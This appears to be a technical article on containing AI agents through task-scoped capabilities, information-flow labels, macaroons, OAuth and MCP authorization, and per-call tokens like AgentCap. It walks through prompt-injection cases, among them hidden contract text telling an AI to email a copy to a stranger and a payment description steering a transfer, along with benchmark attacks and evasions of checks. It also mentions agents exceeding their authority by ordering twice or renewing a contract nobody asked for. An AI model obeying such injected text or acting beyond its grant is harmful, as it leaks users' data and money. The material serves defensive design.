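# Task-scoped capabilities and controlled release: limiting what AI agents can do with data

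## Authority, data flow and why agents need limits on both

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A tool call is the model's request to run an outside function, such as opening a file or sending an email, with arguments the model has chosen. Many agents can both read private data and send messages, so an attack or an ordinary mistake can send that data to someone who shouldn't have it. Two mechanisms limit the damage. A task-scoped capability gives the agent authority for one task only. Controlled release lets sensitive data leave only through an explicit, checked step. Both mechanisms, and most of the vocabulary, come from work on shared computers that began in the 1960s.

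Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a confidential contract, summarise it and email the summary to Alice, who works at a partner company. The contract also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading the file to email a full copy to an address the user has never heard of. The assistant has permission to read the contract and send email because the user's task requires both. Those permissions also allow it to send the full copy to the attacker.

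Authority concerns which operations an agent may perform, while data flow concerns which data may go to which recipients. Permission to send email doesn't imply permission to send a contract to a stranger, or to send the full contract to Alice, who should get only a summary.

Systems can lose the distinction even when somebody has written it down correctly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a policy that permits an agent to send one summary to Alice and records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential for the mail service that omits both restrictions and grants a general permission to send mail. If the agent now writes to Bob, the mail service finds the credential genuine and delivers the message, even though no component has malfunctioned.

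### How a document can steer an agent

An agent works in a loop. The software gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the text the model has already seen, and prompts the model again. In the contract example, the loop might run three times, to read the file, send the email and report back. From the second pass onward, the user's request and the contract are in the same text, and any part of that text can affect the next tool call.

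Attackers exploit this arrangement through prompt injection, placing text in data the agent will read to make the agent follow their instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to language models operating directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting an equivalent fix for language models. The usual defences try to detect injections, train the model to favour real instructions, or mark the data as data. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, all of these try to impose a distinction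 between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. The news site The Record quotes the agency's view that injection will remain a "residual risk", which designers have to manage because no product will remove it. A sensible designer therefore assumes that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and limits what can happen when it does.

Agents can also exceed their authority without an attacker. Zhou and Zhang describe how an agent authorised to buy one item might buy two, because it repeats the order after a timeout even though the first order had gone through.

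### The confused deputy

The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase alludes to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files anywhere in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

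It is hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. Refusing that one file name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and refusing the whole directory might have blocked users who had a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use. A confused deputy is a program that can be led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the compiler's two authorities, but it soon became clear that some applications needed more than two.

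The underlying issue is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes as permission that applies to everything a program does because of who it runs as. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. An agent logged in to its user's mail account has this kind of authority, so every message it sends goes out on the user's authority, no matter who prompted it.

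A capability is an unforgeable token or reference that itself carries permission for a stated operation on a stated resource. (In this literature, the word does not refer to a model's skill.) Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler one capability for the statistics file and have each user supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file then cannot get the compiler to write to it just by naming it.

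The usual alternative is an access control list, which is stored with a resource and names who may use it. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource, an access list stores a column, while a capability list, an idea from the mid-1960s, stores a row. Miller and colleagues argue that the difference goes beyond storage, because the table leaves out how permissions change. An access list has to name its subjects, so in practice it names something stable, such as a user account. A capability system can give every running instance of a program its own permissions. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different. For agents, the practical benefit of capabilities is that permissions can differ from task to task even when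 the user is the same.

Hardy's remedy is less reliable for agents than for compilers. A compiler's code always uses the same capability for the same job, but a language model may not. An agent that held capabilities for both Alice's address and the stranger's might well pick the wrong one after reading the contract. To prevent this, the system must never issue a capability for the stranger's address. A task-scoped capability therefore covers only what one task needs and ends with the task. The system issues it from a grant, which is the record of what the user has authorised. Anyone can then derive a narrower capability from it, but never a wider one. This is called attenuation, and tokens such as Macaroons enforce it with cryptography.

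### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The standard rule for how narrow authority should be is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, which applies well to agents.

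The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because the agent works out its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the same report. One processes approved records on the user's own machine, and the other fetches a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The hosted plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task can be done without the extra access. So it isn't enough to remove the permissions that the agent's proposed plan doesn't need. If A(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires and G is the set that the current grant allows, the system should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. It should ask the user for more permissions only if it can't find one.

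Saltzer and Schroeder pair least privilege with complete mediation, the rule that every access to every object must be checked for authority. They were skeptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Their skepticism seems justified for an agent that runs for hours, because its user may revoke permissions or replace a contact while it is running.

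A reference monitor is a component that must check every protected operation before it happens, resist tampering, and be simple enough for people to verify. For an agent, it sits outside the model. Computer scientists usually credit the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. A main purpose of the designs that follow is to keep the language model out of that base as far as possible.

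In the contract example, the monitor sits between the model and the mail service. When the model requests an email to the stranger, the monitor finds no capability covering that recipient and blocks the call. The email to Alice goes through. But the monitor has checked only the operation and the address, so the message could contain the entire contract or a different client's file that the agent opened earlier.

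### Labels and the lattice

Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where its information can go afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier called this missing control "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a company that prepares mailing lists.

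A label is a mark on data that records who may read it (confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (integrity). Information-flow control carries labels along as a program processes the data and checks them before the data reaches a sink. A sink is any place data can be sent, such as an email address, a web service or a shared file.

Processing usually mixes data, so there has to be a rule for combining labels. Say that A, B and C may read the contract, and that B, C and D may read a price list. An agent writes a summary that draws on both. D must not see the summary, because it may reveal the contract, and A must not see it, because it may reveal the prices. That leaves B and C:

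{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Denning calls the combined label the join, which is the least restrictive label that still satisfies the restrictions on both inputs. Restricting the summary to B alone would also be safe, but needlessly strict.

The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join (least upper bound) and a meet (greatest lower bound). Data that all four people may read is at the bottom. It may flow into {A, B, C} or {B, C, D}, and data with either of those labels may flow up into {B, C}. Data may not flow directly between {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, because it would gain a reader its original label excludes. Denning's own example uses medical, financial and criminal records and combines their categories by union. Intersecting the sets of permitted readers is equivalent, because it takes the union of the readers each set excludes.

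Information can move without being copied. In Denning's example, a program sets b to zero if a is zero, and otherwise leaves b alone. If b was nonzero to begin with, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never touched b. Similarly, if an agent is told to email Alice only if the contract contains a penalty clause, whether an email is sent reveals whether the clause is there, regardless of what the email contains.

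Once the contract has entered the text an agent's model sees, anything the model writes later may depend on it, so a cautious system has to put the contract's label on all later output. Each file the agent reads adds its own label in the same way, and after a dozen files there may be nobody who is allowed to read the result. FIDES and CaMeL, two systems that track labels inside an agent, try to apply them more precisely.

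### Controlled release and endorsement

Suppose the contract's label lists the user and the user's colleagues, but not Alice. The label then forbids the email the user asked for. Strict enforcement would also rule out many other useful programs. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, point out that a password checker reveals a little about the password even when it rejects a guess, and that a published average salary depends on every secret salary. Noninterference, the rule that public output may not depend on secret input at all, would reject both programs.

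Controlled release is an explicit, authorised step that lets restricted data go somewhere its label would otherwise forbid. The technical literature calls this declassification. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, an explicit step that lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the contract's address for notices, the recipient would come from an untrusted document. Checking that address against the company's own directory could serve as the endorsement.

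Sabelfeld and Sands sort published definitions of safe release by four questions: what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. In the contract example, a good design might let the user release the approved summary once, after reading the text, through the one function that sends approved mail.

A policy that covers only some of these questions can fail badly. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a rule that lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The rule limits what may be released but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can request different digits at each purchase and assemble the entire number. The same problem arises if hidden text in the contract can influence what goes into the summary, because the attacker then helps choose what is released, even though the user chose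 the recipient. A policy can also get the "what" question wrong, because releasing a reversible encoding of a secret amounts to releasing the secret, however scrambled the output looks to the person approving it.

A rule about "where" data is released can require restricted data to leave only through the release function, since a single exit is easier to guard. A rule about "when" can tie a release to another event, such as a confirmed payment.

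### How researchers measure protection

Much of the evidence on agent defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 and researchers were still using in 2026. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger. The benchmark places the attacker's text where text from outsiders usually appears, such as in an email or a file.

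Each user task is paired with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace setting, with 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, therefore has 240 cases. The first version had 629 cases across its four settings, built from 97 user tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900, so it and the original paper describe slightly different tests. Ordinary code scores each case by checking whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge.

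Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and AgentDojo measures it both with and without attacks. The two figures need to be read together because an agent that refuses to do anything scores zero on both. An incompetent agent can also look safe. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. Attack success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A defence may stop one fixed wording but fail against an attacker who tries several and keeps whichever works.

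Newer benchmarks include harder legitimate tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the latter of which has longer workflows and includes third-party instructions that the agent should follow. A defence that ignores every instruction in retrieved text would presumably do worse on AgentDyn.

Neither measure counts authority that the agent had but did not use. An agent that could email anyone but resisted all 629 injections would get the same attack success rate as an agent that could email only Alice. Zhou and Zhang want future benchmarks to count this unused authority.

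## Macaroons and OAuth tokens: narrowing a credential to a task

An agent using web services usually proves its authority with a token, a string of text that its software attaches to each request. Most are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. The amount of unused authority the agent holds depends largely on how precisely the token can specify what the user allowed and whether the service checks those limits.

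### The macaroon chain

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a bearer token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons use HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string called the signature. Someone without the key can't produce the right signature for a message or work out the key from signatures they have seen.

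The mail service begins with a root key K, which it keeps to itself, and an identifier id, which can be a random number that lets it find K again. It computes the first signature and hands over id and s₀:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

To restrict this macaroon, the holder writes a condition c₁, known as a caveat, and uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The narrower macaroon contains id, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. Each further caveat cᵢ replaces the signature with sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

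When a request arrives, the service looks up K, recomputes the chain from id through every caveat, and compares the result with the macaroon's signature. If they match, it checks each caveat against the request and acts only if all of them hold.

Suppose the user in the contract example approves the finished summary at 14:00. A broker outside the agent holds a macaroon for sending any mail from the user's account. It adds three caveats:

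- c₁: the only recipient is Alice
- c₂: the message has the same hash as the approved summary
- c₃: the time is before 14:10

(A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that changes if anyone edits the document.) The broker then gives id, the three caveats and s₃ to the agent.

Now the hidden text in the contract persuades the model to write to the stranger. Deleting c₁ doesn't help, because the service would then compute HMAC(HMAC(s₀, c₂), c₃), which doesn't match s₃. To produce the matching signature, the agent would need s₀, and getting s₀ from s₃ would mean recovering HMAC keys from HMAC outputs. Removing only the time limit would require s₂, which the agent also lacks. The agent can use s₃ to add a fourth caveat naming the stranger as the only recipient, but no message can satisfy both c₁ and c₄, so the new macaroon authorises nothing.

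Birgisson and colleagues sketch why this follows from standard assumptions about HMAC, and López-Alt (2013) studied the security of several constructions formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. That work covers the HMAC chain but not how people use it. The broker has to do the narrowing because if the agent ever held s₀, it could present the wide macaroon.

Caveats also restrict only what they mention. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Macaroons issued before the change may contain no caveat about operations, so the service should refuse deletion to all of them by default. Similarly, if the mail service applied c₁ to the "To" line but not to blind copies, the agent could blind-copy the summary to other people. The chain also doesn't record how many times a macaroon has been used, so the agent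 could send Alice the same summary fifty times before 14:10 unless the service records that it has already been sent.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party. For example, the broker might require a fresh statement from the company's approval service that the user has read the text. The approval service would issue that statement as a second macaroon, and the agent's software would bind it to the first before sending both, so that a dishonest recipient couldn't reuse the second one elsewhere. If each statement lasts only a few seconds, the approval service can revoke the agent's access early by declining to issue another.

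Adding caveats and verifying macaroons takes little computation. On a 2.33 GHz server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, against 458 for an RSA signature, the public-key alternative. Their Python prototype took about 55 microseconds to add a caveat and 96 to verify a macaroon, so a broker could easily derive a new one for every tool call. However, only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because verification requires the root key, and anyone who knew that key could also remove the caveats.

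Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Madden's (2024) slides on deploying macaroons list the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them. Some agent researchers still do. Zhou and Zhang, for example, describe CAPMAS, which picks permissions by how well they match the task and then issues macaroons. But an agent that connects to a commercial mail or file service is much more likely to use OAuth.

### What OAuth tokens can express

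OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The user approves the application's request at an authorization server, which issues an access token, and the application sends that token to the service that holds the data. The token's main limit is its scope, a list of strings such as "files.read" or "mail.send". Each service decides what its strings mean. A token usually has an expiry time too.

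Scopes suit permissions that stay the same from day to day. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell consider them adequate for reading a user's profile but not for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. In the contract example, "files.read" and "mail.send" allow everything the user asked for, but also everything in the hidden text's instructions.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extends OAuth to let software trade one token for another. The request can specify the service where the new token will work and the scopes it should carry. The new token can record both the user and the agent acting for that user, which helps an investigator afterwards. A broker could use the exchange to turn a day-long token for mail and files into a ten-minute token for mail alone. The broker still couldn't name Alice as the recipient,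 because the request has no field for a recipient or a document.

A macaroon's holder can't widen it, regardless of anyone's policy, whereas in token exchange the authorization server decides what the new token may do. The old token normally stays valid after the exchange, and revoking it doesn't automatically revoke the new one. DelegateGuard, a system for passing authority between agents, deals with that kind of revocation. A client that requests several scopes at several services is requesting every combination of scope and service. If it asks for "read" and "write" at both a calendar and a document store, it is asking to write to both, even if it only meant to write to the calendar.

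Rich authorization requests come closest to what the contract example needs. The client sends a structured description instead of a bare string. In the standard's example, the description includes an amount of 123.50 euros, the name "Merchant A" and the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows these details to the user, and the payment service then helps enforce them. A mail provider could define a similar type with fields for the recipient and the hash of the message.

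The provider has to define a recipient field itself, though, because none of the standard's five optional common fields (locations, actions, kinds of data, a resource identifier and privileges) serves that purpose. An authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so an unfamiliar restriction produces an error rather than a broader token. It is harder to tell whether one request is narrower than another. "Write" includes "read" in some services but not in others, and Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. Narrowing a token therefore requires separate rules for each service, whereas a macaroon holder only has to append a line to narrow the credential.

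Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the servers that offer tools. Its current authorization rules are in *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July. They are optional and apply only to servers reached over the web. A server running on the user's machine is supposed to take its credentials from its local environment.

Where the rules do apply, they mainly tie each token to one server. The client must name the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service must also obtain a separate token for that call and may not pass on the one it received. These rules stop a malicious calendar server from replaying its token at the mail server, but they don't limit which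 messages the mail server will send.

MCP also lets a client get more permission mid-task through step-up authorization. If a token lacks a scope, the server replies with the scopes the operation needs. The client should then request a new token with those scopes plus all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. This is convenient, but it expands the token's authority, which is the opposite of attenuation. Suppose one server offers both files and mail. The agent starts with permission to read files, adds permission to send mail when the summary is ready, and keeps both. If the client keeps the token, a later task that only involves reading a newsletter will run with permission to send mail.

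| Mechanism | Recipient | Content | Task | Who can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon caveats | If the service can check such a caveat | If the service can check such a caveat | If the service can check a task identifier | Any holder |
| OAuth scopes | Only if the service defines a scope for it | Only if the service defines a scope for it | No standard field | Authorization server |
| Token exchange | No, only the target service | No | No, but it can record the user and the agent | Authorization server |
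| Rich authorization requests | If the service defines a field | If the service defines a field | If the service defines a field | Authorization server |
| MCP authorization (July 2026) | No, only the target server | No | No | Authorization server |

The maintainers of MCP acknowledge some of these gaps in a roadmap updated on 16 November 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They say that authorization assumes a person with a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent whose user isn't there. They plan to work on agent identity, token exchange, and DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a secret key so that a thief can't use the token without the key. The next release is due on 30 March 2027.

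Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, also concern agents, but none is a standard yet. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record which agent is acting for which user. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let clients discover the format of a service's structured permissions, which they currently have to learn through separate arrangements. Neither draft would add a general field for recipients. A third proposal, AAuth (draft 09, dated July), goes further towards narrowing credentials to tasks. It covers permissions for individual tools and optional "missions", according to *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock), a design published by the network company Cloudflare.

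### How a correct policy gets lost

In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user permits one summary to be sent to Alice, but a message reaches Bob. The restrictions are lost because a request for an OAuth token with the "mail.send" scope cannot specify the summary or the recipient. The mail service can therefore check only that the token is genuine, is current, is meant for this service and permits sending mail.

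Zhou and Zhang give a condition that rules this out:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything they allow to happen. The function α restates those effects in the policy's terms, so a call to the mail service becomes something like "send this document to this person". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In words, every effect the implementation allows must be one the policy permits.

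In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains (send, summary, Alice), while the token allows (send, x, y) for any document x and any person y. Allowing a single action outside ⟦P⟧, such as (send, summary, Bob), violates the condition, even if the agent never writes to Bob. The condition doesn't require every action in ⟦P⟧ to be allowed, so a broker that also blocked some messages to Alice would satisfy it, though it would frustrate the user.

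The macaroon from earlier does better because it restricts both recipient and content. Whether it meets the condition depends on what the user meant by "one summary". If the user meant that the agent may send the summary only once, two identical messages to Alice violate the policy, even though either would be allowed alone. For limits like this, Zhou and Zhang apply the condition to whole histories of actions, and the macaroon does not meet it unless the mail service records what it has sent.

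α is the weak spot because someone has to describe what each tool really does. For example, the mail provider could start sending a copy of every message to an outside analytics company without changing the tool's name or arguments. Unless someone updates the description, the check will pass and the summary will go to a company the user never approved. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", explicit lists of what a tool may read, send and change, which developers would have to revise whenever the tool's behaviour changed. They think software could check the condition automatically if the policy language is simple enough, α never leaves out a possible effect, and the agent has no route around the controls. These requirements are hard to meet when someone else runs the mail service.

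Developers can restore the lost restrictions by modifying the mail service to enforce them, as it would with a macaroon or a structured permission. Alternatively, a separate component can enforce them before the request reaches the mail service, which works even if the service supports no permission narrower than "mail.send".

### What Cloudflare and OpenAI recommend

Silverlock's design for Cloudflare takes the second route. When a task starts, an access engine takes an approved template for that type of task and removes any permission that the user or the agent service doesn't have. The agent can't add to the permissions that remain. A broker issues a credential that expires no later than the end of the task, and binds it to a key that is never exposed to the model.

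Binding a credential to a key doesn't protect the contents of a request. Silverlock points out that a DPoP proof covers the web address and the type of request, but not the request's body or the tool's arguments. If a mail service takes the recipient in the body, as many do, the proof would be equally valid for a message to the stranger. The design therefore requires the agent's software to freeze the complete request, including the recipient, before the access engine checks it, and then to send exactly what the engine approved.

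The design also removes permissions as the task proceeds, through what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. In the worked example, a finance agent has ten minutes to compare a payment processor's report with two ledgers and post a summary to colleagues. At the start it may fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post the summary. The report is sensitive, so the system cuts off access to the processor and its support desk before the model sees it. One of the ledgers contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the system refuses when the agent tries to follow it.

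The final summary can't convey much information either, because its format allows only a status and some totals, with no free text. That format works for a reconciliation report, but the contract summary has to be prose, and checking the recipient doesn't establish whether the prose reveals more than Alice should know. Silverlock concedes that the design can't prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised or through an output format that is too broad. The design also doesn't solve the problem of one agent serving several people with different permissions.

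OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends a similar sequence. Starting a task creates a task token tied to the agent and the person who requested the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each meant for one resource and action. In the guide's example, an agent processing invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

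A payment service that checks only the payee and the amount would let that through. The token needs to restrict the payment's purpose, but a purpose is much harder to encode than a name or a number. OpenAI's answer is to combine task-scoped authority with a separate approval for new commitments. That seems sensible, but someone must decide in advance which payments count as new commitments. Silverlock has the same difficulty with task templates and suggests using logs of past runs to revise them, with a person approving each change. IntentCap, a system that works out what a task permits, addresses this problem more directly.

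Neither document reports any tests, so there are no attack success rates or utility scores to compare with the benchmark results for other designs. Silverlock describes a reference architecture and works through an invented incident, and OpenAI offers advice to security managers. Both companies sell products in this area. Their guidance is good evidence of what two large suppliers think customers should build.

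### What a short lifetime protects against

All of this guidance favours credentials that expire quickly. This is a sound defence against theft, because tokens end up in logs, caches and the memory of crashed programs, and someone who finds a ten-minute token the next morning can't use it. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens for this reason. Expiry also separates tasks. If the agent reads a poisoned newsletter an hour after finishing with the contract, the credential for writing to Alice will have already expired.

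A short token lifetime doesn't prevent a wrong call made while the token is valid. The agent reads the contract, and its next tool call may come seconds later. Cutting the lifetime from ten minutes to one would still leave the attacker plenty of time, and cutting it much further would start to interrupt legitimate work. Tying the token to a key doesn't help either, because the agent's own software makes the call and has the key. In Silverlock's finance example, the credential was still valid when the agent tried to open the support case, and the original ceiling had allowed that operation. The attack failed because the system had since removed the permission.

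An agent can also keep its access for longer than a token's stated lifetime. OAuth clients can often hold refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so an agent that keeps renewing a ten-minute token all day has access all day. Silverlock's design guards against this by checking the original ceiling at each renewal, and it does not allow the task's maximum lifetime to be extended.

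OpenAI suggests a more useful measure than a token's lifetime, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before somebody else has to make a decision. An agent with a "mail.send" token could send the whole contract to a stranger whether the token lasts ten minutes or one. Restricting the token to sending Alice the approved summary lowers the maximum effect, even if the token lasts all afternoon. AgentCap applies this kind of restriction to individual tool calls.

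## AgentCap: a signed permission for each tool call

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Every tool call passes through the framework, so it would be a convenient place to check whether the user authorised the call. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic (*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*) looked for such a check in LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of them checked the values in a call by default.

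They do limit which tools are available to the model. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", meaning that a developer can decide whether an agent has, for example, a refund tool. It doesn't involve capability tokens. When the model calls a tool, LangChain looks it up by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit also restricts the agent to a list of actions and to whatever its Stripe key permits, but within those limits it forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them. A format check can't catch an attacker's account number, because it has the same format as a legitimate one.

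To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model output that requested changing a shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code made the change in a mock payment system. Developers can add their own checks or ask a person to approve each call, so the finding applies only to the defaults. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may do more.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August in *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran a scripted agent on LangGraph and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. Only LangGraph appears in both audits. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells controls of this kind, but anyone can check their claims against public code. They also point out that none of these frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

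### ScopeGate's fixed lists

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a short piece of ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if the operator's policy lists the tool and every restricted argument has a value on the operator's list. A payment must also be a finite number below a set limit. Some actions need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and helps prevent the kind of duplicate order that Zhou and Zhang describe. ScopeGate denies all other calls, including any that cause an error during the check.

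No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even in a draft, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it.

In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 hand-written evasions, some of which used invisible characters or look-alike letters. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts made over 40 rounds by a model playing the attacker, which was told why each attempt had failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. The tests also exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which rejected an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. It therefore accepted the special value "not a number", which is never greater than anything.

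Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have invented per-call authorisation or to have found a formal vulnerability in any framework, and describes ScopeGate as containment rather than a cure. The zeros apply only to the attacks tested.

A fixed list works well for a shop that always pays out to the same account, but less well for a personal assistant whose user may want to pay somebody new every day. AgentCap handles this by taking the permitted value from the user's own request.

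### The token and the gateway

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a separate capability for each tool call. The model proposes a call and picks an intent, such as "pay_bill", from a short list. A wrapper that replaces the agent's usual tools passes the proposal to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it signs a token. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the real tool.

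The token is a list of thirteen fields:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

- j identifies the token, and ρ points to the log entry for the decision to issue it.
- u and s are the agent and the session that may use it.
- a, r and i are the action, the resource and the declared intent.
- q and e are the times of issue and expiry, and b is the number of calls allowed.
- θ is the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token.
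- P lists the permissions the agent must already have, and G lists the groups that determine which permissions it may not combine with this one.

The engine signs these fields with a private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. The gateway therefore can't issue tokens, whereas a service that verifies macaroons can issue them. The gateway also checks whether the token has been revoked or its calls used up, since the signature can't show either. It then confirms that the token hasn't expired, that it names the agent presenting it, and that its action and resource match the call.

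The token's thirteen fields don't include the call's arguments. For example, a token for a bank transfer lists the account's transfers as its resource but doesn't list the recipient. The policy engine checks the recipient before signing, so the protection depends on the wrapper sending exactly the arguments the engine checked. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include the wrapper in the trusted computing base, along with the engine, the gateway and the keys. Adding a hash of the arguments to the token would let the gateway confirm the match itself.

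### Seven conditions for a token

The policy engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not sandboxed, meaning cut off from its permissions after suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Every protected argument has acceptable provenance.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens, in the same session, for any permissions this one requires.
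7. The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

The intent check ties each permission to a purpose the policy author has already approved. By itself, it does little against prompt injection, because the model chooses the intent, and a model following an attacker's instructions can declare "pay_bill" as easily as one following the user's.

The provenance check is harder to get around. The policy author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and certain fields the application maintains. Free text from documents, messages and web pages is untrusted. As the agent works, AgentCap records which source each value came from. The engine refuses a call if a protected argument appears only in untrusted text. It accepts an argument that also appears in a trusted source, so an attacker can't block a legitimate payment just by mentioning the payee.

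### Paying a friend

The banking policy lets the agent use the send_money tool to pay a bill or send a payment only if the agent has a trust score of at least 0.8 and already holds permission to read the balance. The token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The recipient is a protected argument.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send €60 to a friend and types the friend's account number. The agent reads the user's recent transactions, which include a one-cent payment from a stranger. The payment's description tells the agent to transfer money to the stranger's account. If the model proposes that transfer, the engine finds the account number only in the untrusted description and does not issue a token. When the model proposes paying the friend, the engine finds the account number in the user's request and issues a token. The gateway lets the payment through, and the token is used up.

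The same policy would not stop the agent from sending the friend €6,000, because the amount isn't a protected argument. ScopeGate's ceiling would limit that loss. The policy author could protect the amount too, but the engine might then reject an amount the agent calculated correctly, such as half of a restaurant bill, because it appears in no source.

The trust score could cause trouble of its own. By default an agent starts at 0.8, exactly the level that send_money requires. Each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. A normal outcome raises a score t only slightly:

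t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

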